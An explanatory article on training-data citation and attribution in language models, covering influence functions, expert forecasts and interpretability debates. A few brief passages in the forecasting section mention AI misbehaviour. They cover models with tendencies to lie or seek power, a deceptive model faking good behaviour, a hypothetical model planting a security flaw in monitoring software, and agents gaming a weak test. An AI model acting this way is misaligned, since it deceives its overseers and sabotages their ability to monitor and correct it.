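# Will AI models soon be able to cite the training data behind their answers?

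## What citing training data would mean

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, which learn most of what they can state about the world from an enormous collection of documents called the training corpus. When they answer a factual question, they usually don't indicate which documents the answer draws on. Training data citation would link the answer to the training text that produced it. A related goal is to explain an answer by describing the computation that led to it. Whether either will become reliable in the next few years depends a good deal on what counts as a "source".

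### How a model learns, and what it keeps

Training starts with text, most of it from the web. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), Barolo reports that pages collected by the nonprofit Common Crawl make up 85.3% of Dolma, a published corpus of three trillion tokens. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares the prediction with the token that follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right token more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. Later rounds use much smaller sets of instructions, example answers and feedback to turn the text predictor into an assistant. For Olmo 3, a family of models with openly documented training data,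 *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the first stage at 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 terabytes, and the final stage at 45 billion tokens.

All these adjustments change the same parameters. Each parameter's final value results from many small changes made in response to unrelated documents, but it does not record those changes, just as a bank balance does not list the deposits behind it. Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, contrast this with a search engine, which keeps an index from words to pages. Training leaves no comparable mapping back to individual documents. A developer can keep a separate log of the training data, but a list of trillions of tokens does not show which of them mattered for one answer.

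The parameters also don't have room for the text itself. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure held for a model with 7 billion parameters, it could memorise roughly 3 gigabytes, about 1/7,500 of Olmo 3's first-stage data. So if the model retains anything from most documents, it must be patterns they share with other documents.

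Researchers only partly understand how models store facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which the network combines the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" into one internal feature, and the weights leading out of that feature add associated facts, such as that he plays basketball. Real models are messier. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on prompts such as one asking for Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They replaced the activity of selected layers with activity from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, and looked for the smallest set of layers that, left unchanged, still yielded "German". For most facts the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts also had at least one backup route through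 a different set of layers. We therefore can't expect to find a fact in a single place in the network, let alone a label there recording its source.

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which can make the source of a fact ambiguous even before training begins. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, for which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing web material. If the model learned a fact from a rephrased page, one could reasonably cite either the paraphrase or the original page.

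### References written from memory

A model without search generates a source's author, title and year the same way it generates any other text, by predicting one probable token at a time. A famous paper's details appear so often in the training data that the model tends to predict them correctly. For an obscure one, the most plausible title may not belong to any real paper. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and all were wrong. The paper's theory links such errors to how rarely a fact appears in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first training stage. Later training often fails to fix this because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so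 models score better by guessing.

AI models sometimes invent references, and studies have measured how often. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected almost 70,000 references from ten commercial models and looked them up in three scholarly databases. Between 11.4% and 56.8% had no match, depending on the model. A web check of 75 unmatched references found that 8 were real, so the true rates of invention are somewhat lower. *GhostCite* (2026) reports rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models. Many of the models in these studies are small or well behind the leaders of late 2026, so the figures are not estimates for the best assistants. Web search reduces the problem, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found invented references even from models that could search.

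More accurate references are welcome, but even if they were all real and relevant, they would not show where the answer came from. A model can learn a fact from a hundred news stories and learn from somewhere else that a certain book is usually cited for it.

### Four things a "source" could be

Take a plain factual answer: the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. Someone who asks for its source could want any of the following.

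| Kind of source | What it is | What it takes to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting source | A document that backs up the answer, whether or not the model ever learned from it | The answer and a good search engine |
| Matching document | A training document that shares wording with the answer, or that the model represents as similar to it | A searchable copy of the training corpus, and for the second sort the model as well |
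| Causal source | Training data without which the answer would have been different | Retraining without the data, or a trustworthy estimate of the result |
| Internal explanation | A correct account, in terms people understand, of the computation that produced the answer | Access to the parameters, and experiments that alter the computation |

A history of the bridge published online last week would be an excellent supporting source, although the model cannot have learned from it. A search of the corpus for the words "bridge" and "opened in 1932" might find a page about Lambeth Bridge in London, which opened the same year. That page matches the answer but doesn't support it. Because the bridge is so famous, its opening date presumably appears in thousands of training documents. A model retrained without one of them would almost certainly still answer 1932, so no single document is a causal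 source, although the whole group is. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Marie Curie's birthplace, which dozens of differently worded articles may state. An internal explanation might trace how the network combines the name of the bridge with the request for a date, and which layers then supply the year, but it would not identify any document.

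If a single council newsletter mentions the opening of an obscure footbridge, however, that newsletter may be the supporting source, the matching document and the causal source. Or the date may not be in the training data, and the model may guess it from the usual age of such bridges. The causal sources are then pages about other bridges, and if the guess is wrong, no document can honestly be cited to support it.

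Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a model could finish word for word, deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, because near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments remained in the data and some passages were predictable, like counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut the figure to about 1%. The models were small, at most 2.8 billion parameters, but the general lesson for citation is that an exact match in the corpus can be genuine without being necessary for the output.

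The passages that best support an answer can also differ from those that most influence it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tests this by giving a model of 8 billion parameters one extra training step on passages from its own corpus. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that state a fact, but passages chosen by a method that estimates influence raised the probability of the right answer over two and a half times as much. Some of these only hinted at the answer. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave the writer's birthplace as Amsterdam. The test measures the effect of adding text, which is not quite the same as the effect of having left it out. The gap between support and influence narrowed as models grew, but remained at the largest size. *DataDignity*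 (2026), which presents a tool for ranking candidate source documents, cautions that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, but does not establish that the document caused it.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Researchers call both jobs "attribution", which has caused a lot of confusion. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives each a formal definition. Corroborative attribution takes a piece of an answer and a document, and returns 1 if the document corroborates that piece and 0 if it does not. "Corroborates" can mean that the document contains the same words as the piece, paraphrases it, or implies it. The test doesn't depend on the model, so the same documents would corroborate the same answer from a different model.

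Contributive attribution is defined for a model *M* and its training corpus *D*. It scores a document *s* from 0 to 1 for its importance to an answer by comparing *M* with a second model trained on *D* without *s*. Most existing methods compare the two models' loss on the original answer, which is higher when a model assigns that answer a lower probability. These methods include influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the two models' answers instead. Suppose *M* gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without *s* answers "3,475,000 meters", it makes the same claim, so *s* did not contribute to it. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", it no longer makes that claim, so *s* did contribute. The difference matters to a reader because a document can measurably change the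 loss even when removing it would leave the answer unchanged.

Sources that support an answer are called corroborative, and sources that helped cause it are called contributive. A document that matches the answer may be either, both or neither. An explanation of the model's internal workings fits neither category. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts methods by whether they trace an output to a model, to parts of that model, to its training data or to outside documents.

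Under the leave-one-out definition, each source of a well-known fact would score close to zero. Thousands of pages give the date of the Sydney bridge, so removing any one of them would barely change the answer, though together they account for it. Worledge and colleagues leave the influence of groups of documents to future work, and anyone who wants to divide credit among authors will need a rule for handling such groups.

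### What a forecast must fix

The claim that AI will soon cite its training data is too vague to judge unless it specifies the kind of source and the models. Barolo distinguishes proprietary models, whose makers disclose little about their data, from open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data usually stays private, and from the few projects that release everything. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, considers training data citation realistic only where the model is open and its corpus documented. Success on a small open model would not mean that the leading closed models could do the same.

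The forecast must also specify who receives the citation. A developer can search a private corpus and run days of computation for one answer, an outside auditor might do so under an agreement, and an ordinary user expects a link within seconds. The standard of reliability depends on the citation's purpose. Worledge and colleagues note that one trustworthy document is enough to check a fact, whereas paying authors requires finding every important contributor, and finding the same ones each time. A usable system would also have to report when an answer has no identifiable source. Finally, the forecast needs a date, and "the next few years" can reasonably mean 2027 to 2030.

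Two forecasts show how much these choices matter. The first is that by 2027 most users of a leading chatbot will be able to open a web page that supports a factual sentence in its answers. Assistants that search the web already come close to this. The second is that by 2030 an outside auditor will be able to name the training documents whose removal would change a leading closed model's answer, and be right nine times in ten. Scoring the second forecast directly would require retraining a frontier model many times. The alternative is to agree on a cheaper substitute test.

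People want citations for several reasons, which call for different kinds of source. Silvello lists three functions of citation in scholarship (verification, credit and provenance) and observes that work on LLMs has focused almost entirely on verification. Readers who want to check a fact need a supporting source. Authors who want credit or payment need evidence that their work affected the answer. A copyright dispute may depend on both a close match and proof that the model learned from the work. Developers want to trace a false or abusive reply to the text the model learned it from, so they can remove that text. Worledge and colleagues argue that this requires contributive and corroborative attribution together, because the most influential documents may have no visible connection with the reply, and deleting them might not change it.

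## What surveys, markets and company leaders have predicted

No public survey or prediction market appears to have asked when LLMs will cite their training data. Most forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, such as write software or prove theorems. A few are about whether people will understand how AI does these things internally, and these seem to be the closest forecasts available. Most of them are cautious about the next few years, although many similar forecasters have badly underestimated AI in other respects.

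### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues surveyed people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered each participant $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those they reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and the peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gave fuller figures.

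In one question, Grace and colleagues asked whether users of "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028" would be able "to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". "True reasons" meant the AI's own correct explanation, in terms people can follow, of how it had arrived at the choice internally, even if the choice was wrong. Of the 912 people who answered, 26% thought it very unlikely that users would be able to know them (below 10%), 35% unlikely (10–40%), 20% about as likely as not, 15% likely (60–90%) and 5% very likely (above 90%).

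The median answer was "unlikely", and only 20% gave better than even odds. If each person's probability lay in the middle of the band they chose, the average would be about 36%.

The question is a good match for internal explanation, but it requires that the AI give the explanation itself and that ordinary users be able to get it. It would not count if a team of specialists spent a month correctly tracing one answer through a model's parameters. The wording doesn't specify how often the explanations must be correct, so two respondents with the same expectations about the technology could have given quite different answers.

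A companion question asked between 649 and 667 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance. This condition is easier to meet than the 2028 one, because a single trustworthy system would satisfy it, whereas the 2028 question is about typical systems. Yet the median was only one band higher. In 2023, at least, these researchers did not expect the problem of truthful explanation to be solved soon.

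The survey's low response rate is normal for a large expert survey, and Grace and colleagues found little evidence that the people who chose to reply were unusual. A bigger worry is that small changes in wording greatly changed the answers to other questions. Respondents asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The combined estimate was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation. Grace and colleagues report only one wording of the question about true reasons, so we don't know how much a different wording would have changed those answers. They also point out that the respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting.

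The survey is also three years old, and most of its respondents had been using chatbots for less than a year. AlexChalk (2025) asked on an online forum for a newer one (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", but they do not seem to have appeared. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, still relies on the 2023 round for researchers' views on when AI will match humans.

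### Yudkowsky's prediction market

The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky created the market *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. It will resolve to yes if someone has found a pattern inside an LLM that is useful to the model and whose meaning AI researchers and cognitive scientists would not have recognised in 2006. On 9 May 2026 the price implied a 26% chance of this. Yudkowsky will settle the market by personal judgment.

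The market's description includes an example that would not count. Researchers claimed to have found where an LLM called GPT-J stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, and by altering that part of the network they made the model place the tower in Rome. Yudkowsky excludes this because programmers could already represent such a fact decades ago. The altered model could also give directions from Berlin to the tower in Rome, but nobody had worked out how it did so. Finding map coordinates inside a model would not count either, nor would finding a statistical method already in use in 2006. Yudkowsky wants a pattern that helps explain something only recent AI can do, such as talk like a person.

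The bar is very low in one way, since one pattern in one model would be enough, but the pattern has to be new, and an explanation can be correct without being novel. Suppose a researcher showed exactly how a model gets from the name of the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1932, and every step turned out to be a kind of lookup that a programmer of the 1980s would have understood. The market would still resolve to "no", even though the internal explanation was complete. Someone could also discover a new pattern without making the answers users see any less opaque. The 26% therefore reflects how much traders expect researchers to learn about the most distinctive abilities of LLMs, mixed with their guesses about how Yudkowsky will rule, rather than the chance of explaining factual answers.

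### Anthropic's goal and DeepMind's change of aims

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a more ambitious target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei's personal bet is on a later date. On the field's current course, he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035) it will have a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he compares to an MRI scan. Because the company's goal is earlier than the whole range in his bet, it is better read as an aspiration than as a forecast.

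Detecting problems is also different from explaining answers. The problems Amodei has in mind include tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safety training. Inspecting a model's internals might reveal a tendency to deceive without showing why the model gave 1932 as the date of a bridge. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had mapped only some 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, out of perhaps a billion or more. The essay is also advocacy for more research, disclosure rules and controls on chip exports to China, and it mentions that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage in industries that especially value explanations.

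Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded in a personal capacity. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the computation inside a trained network. Many people in AI safety believe it offers a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model could easily fake good behaviour, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. Nanda no longer believes this. The best available tools introduce errors of their own, and he sees no reason to think these difficulties are easier to overcome than the weaknesses of behavioural tests. Without a major breakthrough, he expects neither approach to be highly reliable against AI far more intelligent than people. He would use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

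Amodei and Nanda could both be right, because Nanda tentatively defines "highly reliable" as something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, a far stricter standard than detecting most problems. The difference matters for citation because an explanation that is correct 80% of the time might help a developer looking for a fault but be useless to a court.

Nanda's team later changed its goals. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the field had long aimed for a near-complete understanding of models, and he bluntly dismissed the results. His own team had spent most of 2024 on a technique for splitting a model's activity into recognisable concepts. He felt he had learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly trying to improve the technique's scores for reconstructing the model. The team made progress once it began asking what it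 could do with the technique. The technique was good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The team now picks a practical objective, finds a task on which it can measure progress with today's models, and aims to check after about two weeks whether an idea is worth pursuing.

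This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that chatbots will soon explain every answer, since that would seem to require something close to the understanding that the team has stopped pursuing. But researchers could still use the new approach to explain a few important outputs. Nanda imagines catching a model that has put a serious security flaw into monitoring software. The developers would need to know whether the model was confused or malicious, and he considers this a very tractable problem for interpretability researchers. Experts with full access to the model could be doing such investigations routinely years before users can get an accurate explanation on demand.

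Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, is more hopeful, though it has an obvious interest in the field's success. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho points out that researchers can observe every number in a neural network and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which biologists cannot do with a living brain. He adds that models seem to organise what they learn in ways that people can recognise, and that AI can take over much of the tedious work of labelling a model's parts. He also guesses that the field had fewer than 150 full-time researchers, so there may be easy discoveries left to make. He gives no date, calls the timeline uncertain and says that success is not guaranteed.

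Ho also comes closer to discussing training data than Amodei or Nanda. He wants debugging tools that trace bad outputs back to parts of the model and to "sets of training data", for both individual outputs and aggregate behaviour. His best argument is that complete access to a network makes it possible, in principle, to observe how it computes an answer. But that access doesn't reveal which documents gave the parameters their values, so the argument doesn't extend to tracing training data.

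### How far these forecasts apply to training data

An explanation of a model's internal computation doesn't identify any training document, and a developer could find a document that caused an answer by retraining the model, without understanding anything about the computation. So a forecast about explaining a model's computation doesn't necessarily apply to tracing its answers to training data.

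Explaining an answer and identifying its causal sources both require access to the model's parameters, a good deal of computing power and some way to check the result. Someone who doubts that researchers will manage this for explanations by 2028 therefore has some reason to doubt that they will manage it for causal sources. The two tasks differ most in how the results can be checked. Retraining the model would in principle show whether the causal sources are right, although this is very expensive for a large model, whereas no single experiment can establish that an explanation has left nothing important out. For this reason, the pessimism of respondents to the 2023 survey may be somewhat too strong if applied to causal sources.

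The survey can't help us predict the easier kinds of citation, because finding a supporting source or a matching document doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

Training data citation is also hard to forecast because it depends on what companies are willing to do. For milestones such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, whether or not any lab would want to. That is a sensible way to forecast a capability, but it would leave out much of what determines whether the public ever sees a citation, because nobody outside a company can link an answer to documents the company keeps secret. People who campaign for citation don't forecast what companies will do either. Jaron Lanier's proposal to credit the people whose data contributed to an answer, for instance,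 is about what developers ought to build.

### How well AI forecasters have done

Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when AI would be able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into an estimate of a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. OpenAI solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

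Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

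This was far from the only miss. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects predictions from AI specialists, economists, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and others. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a coding forecast that became outdated almost immediately. Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), and Todd's own were among those that underestimated progress.

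| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in the survey by Grace and colleagues | A 50% chance by about 2050 that AI could solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems | Navier–Stokes in September 2026, the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Superforecasters, cited by Williams | A 10% chance of a further Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
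| The mathematician Terence Tao, cited by Williams | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis perhaps in 2050 | November 2026 |
| The median LEAP expert, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute | 33% on the hard problems of a coding benchmark by the end of 2030 | 33% on one quarter's set of problems soon after the survey closed |
| Benjamin Todd | 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

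Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still predicted progress that was too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If the same pattern held for interpretability, the researchers' 2028 estimate would be too low and Anthropic's 2027 goal slightly too early.

Some forecasts have been accurate or too high, though. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' expected dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks assessed in both 2016 and 2023. Timelines for human-level AI have shortened, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers are responding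 to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing it some 15 to 25 years away.

There are better reasons to doubt that the errors carry over. The biggest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A model can try thousands of approaches to a proof, discard the failures and learn from whatever works. It can't do this as easily with explanations, because an explanation may sound convincing and still misdescribe the computation. Williams similarly suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend very far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

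The proof illustrates that people can check a result long before they understand it. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. People can inspect every step of this proof, which they cannot do with the reasoning inside an LLM, but they still have a great deal of work to do before they understand it.

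Faster progress in AI could even make the 2028 estimate too high. The question was about the typical leading systems of that year. Respondents who expected AI not to prove famous theorems until 2050 were presumably imagining much weaker systems than the ones that will exist in 2028, and weaker systems may be easier to explain. Amodei describes interpretability as being in a race with the intelligence of models, but forecasters who underestimated progress in intelligence did not necessarily underestimate progress in interpretability.

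### Automated research

The most serious argument for expecting reliable citation sooner is that AI may soon do the research needed to achieve it. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, moved the group's forecasts much earlier. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab.

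The survey's respondents thought a truthful explanation unlikely for typical systems in 2028 and gave even odds that at least some systems would manage it in 2043. As a rough calculation, suppose that automated researchers arrive at the start of 2028 and make the relevant research five times faster. The fifteen years of work between those dates would then take three, moving the date for even odds to around 2031. Very little would change for 2028 itself, so anyone persuaded by the AI Futures Project should revise estimates for 2030 much more than estimates for 2028.

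The size of the speed-up is unknown. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. METR (2025) reports significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Some people expect economically transformative effects once AI can automate AI research, and others doubt it. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that such automation could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

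Automated researchers would not speed up all work equally. They should be most useful where they can measure their own success. This is fairly easy for methods that find causal sources, at least on small models, because agents can retrain a model without the chosen documents and check whether the predicted effect was right. A team of AI agents could propose a method, test it, adjust it and repeat the process continuously. Retraining a frontier model would still take an enormous amount of computing power, even with many more researchers. For internal explanations, the agents would first need a test that rejects plausible but wrong accounts. If the test were poor, they might get very good at passing it without finding correct explanations. Goodfire reports promising results from using automated agents in its interpretability research, but this is still some way from solving the problem of how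 to check the agents' work.

Labs would also have to assign the agents to this work. A company with a million automated researchers might use nearly all of them to make its next model more capable, and that model would then need explaining too. Nanda bases his pessimism on the pace of human research and leaves automated research out of his forecast because he doesn't feel able to reason about it. He thinks a large amount of it is reasonably likely to happen before superintelligence and could produce breakthroughs nobody expects.

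On balance, automated research is a good reason to expect better methods by 2030 for tracing an answer to the training data that caused it, especially for developers working on their own models. It is a weaker reason to expect trustworthy explanations by then, and an even weaker reason to expect public citations from the leading closed models. Better methods might make citations easier to provide, but companies would still have to agree to reveal what data they trained their models on.

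## How influence is calculated, and the limits of the theory

To test each document's influence directly, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, which would take a billion training runs for a corpus of a billion documents. Influence functions instead use the finished model to estimate the results of that retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how much one data point affects an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Many of the methods researchers now apply to LLMs build on it or try to fix its weaknesses.

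### Deriving the formula

The mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 is 8. Removing the 20 lowers the mean to 5, a change of −3. An influence function estimates this change without recalculating the mean.

The mean of a set of numbers can be seen as the result of training. Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ (theta), and its loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)², which grows as θ gets further from z. The value of θ with the lowest average loss over the set is the mean. The same principle applies to an LLM, but θ stands for billions of parameters and z is a passage of text.

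Let n be the number of training examples, ℓ(z, θ) the loss on one example, and L(θ) the average loss over all n. The aim of training is to find the parameters with the lowest average loss, which we can call θ₀. To study one example, give it a little extra weight, ε (epsilon), and minimise this instead:

L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 leaves the average unchanged, while setting it to −1/n cancels the example's share, which amounts to removing the example. The influence function is based on the rate at which the best θ changes as ε moves away from 0, and on the assumption that this rate stays constant until ε reaches −1/n.

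At the lowest point of a smooth curve, the slope is zero. For a model with many parameters, the gradient, written ∇, lists the slope with respect to each one. So for any value of ε, the best parameters satisfy

∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

If ε changes slightly, θ has to shift to restore the balance. The size of the shift depends on how quickly the slopes of L change as θ moves, and this is what the Hessian, H, describes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ₀, with one row and one column for each parameter. A small shift Δθ changes the slopes by H Δθ, which has to cancel the push from the reweighted example, ε ∇ℓ(z, θ₀). Solving for the shift gives

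Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ₀)

The inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply along one parameter as along another, the same push moves the first only a hundredth as far. Without the inverse, we would calculate the same movement for both.

Finally, let f(θ) be whatever we want to explain, such as the model's loss on its answer. Setting ε to −1/n and multiplying the shift by the slopes of f gives the influence function:

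change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ₀) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ₀)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If f is the loss on the answer, a positive score means removing the document would make the answer less probable, so the document helped to produce it.

For the five numbers, the slope of the loss on 20 is θ − 20, which is −12 when θ is 8. The second derivative is 1, so H and its inverse are both 1. We want the change in the mean itself, so f is θ, with a slope of 1. The formula therefore predicts a change of −12/5, or −2.4, while the true change is −3.

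The prediction falls short because H is the curvature with all five numbers present. Removing the 20 takes away a fifth of that curvature, so the loss is flatter and the mean moves further. Dividing −2.4 by the remaining curvature, 0.8, gives exactly −3. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this correction a one-step Newton update in *A Survey of Data Attribution*.

For the mean of n numbers, the formula recovers (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 80% with five numbers and 99.9% with a thousand. It becomes more accurate with more data because each example contributes less of the curvature. But *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) found that when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, the standard formula is often imprecise and tends to underestimate the effect of removing data, even for simple models. The paper's rescaled version is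 much more accurate and needs little extra computation.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 quintillion entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. Researchers usually start by replacing it with a similar matrix built from first derivatives, and by ignoring interactions between layers. Even then, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million parameters, so its part of the matrix has some 280 trillion entries.

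A method called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) shrinks this much further. At each token, the gradient for a connection in the network is the product of the activity entering the connection and an error signal coming back from its output. K-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, which isn't strictly true. Under that assumption, the average of their products equals the product of their averages, so two matrices with 34 million entries in total can replace the 280 trillion. EK-FAC, the "eigenvalue-corrected" version, keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds and remeasures the curvature along each. This provably approximates the matrix better, but it takes another pass through the training data, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found that it did not clearly improve attribution.

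Another approach is to compress the gradients. Multiplying each one by a random matrix can reduce billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. The matrix of curvatures is then small enough to invert directly. However, Deng and colleagues point out that preserving dot products does not guarantee that compression also preserves the result of multiplying by H⁻¹. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2025) compressed the incoming activity and the returning error signal separately, which made the calculation up to 6,500 times faster than methods that need more computation on a model of 8 billion parameters. The simplest shortcut is to leave out the Hessian and rank documents by how similar their gradients are to the answer's.

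Researchers can also follow the training run. If the adjustment made for a document also reduces the loss on the answer we want to explain, the document helped. Gradient tracing, best known from TracIn, adds up these contributions using a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. It doesn't require a Hessian, but it doesn't account for how later training changes a document's effect.

Unrolled differentiation accounts for how a document's influence depends on when it appeared in training and what the model learned afterwards, which the classical formula ignores. It starts with a slight change in the document's weight at the step where the document appeared, then carries the resulting change in the parameters through every later step. In the simplest kind of training, each step multiplies that change by 1 minus the product of the learning rate (the step size) and the curvature. With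 a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, about half a percent of the change remains after 50 steps. In a flatter direction, with a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains.

Unrolling requires a record of every update, which is impractical for a large model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. This method, SOURCE, needed only six checkpoints in the paper's experiments and predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods. It also suits models trained in several stages, as LLMs are. The classical formula assumes that the final parameters are optimal for all the stages combined, but later training may have erased some of what the model learned in the first stage. Sindlinger and colleagues nevertheless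 left SOURCE out of their tests on language models because it does not scale well to many questions.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. But a neural network's loss has many low points, flat stretches and directions that curve downwards, and developers usually stop training before the loss settles. H may then have no inverse. Researchers can make it invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping, but this also changes what they are estimating.

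Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch may end at a different low point, whereas the formula describes the neighbourhood of the existing one.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones.
- Retraining an unfinished model to convergence changes it partly because it gets more training, which has nothing to do with the missing example.
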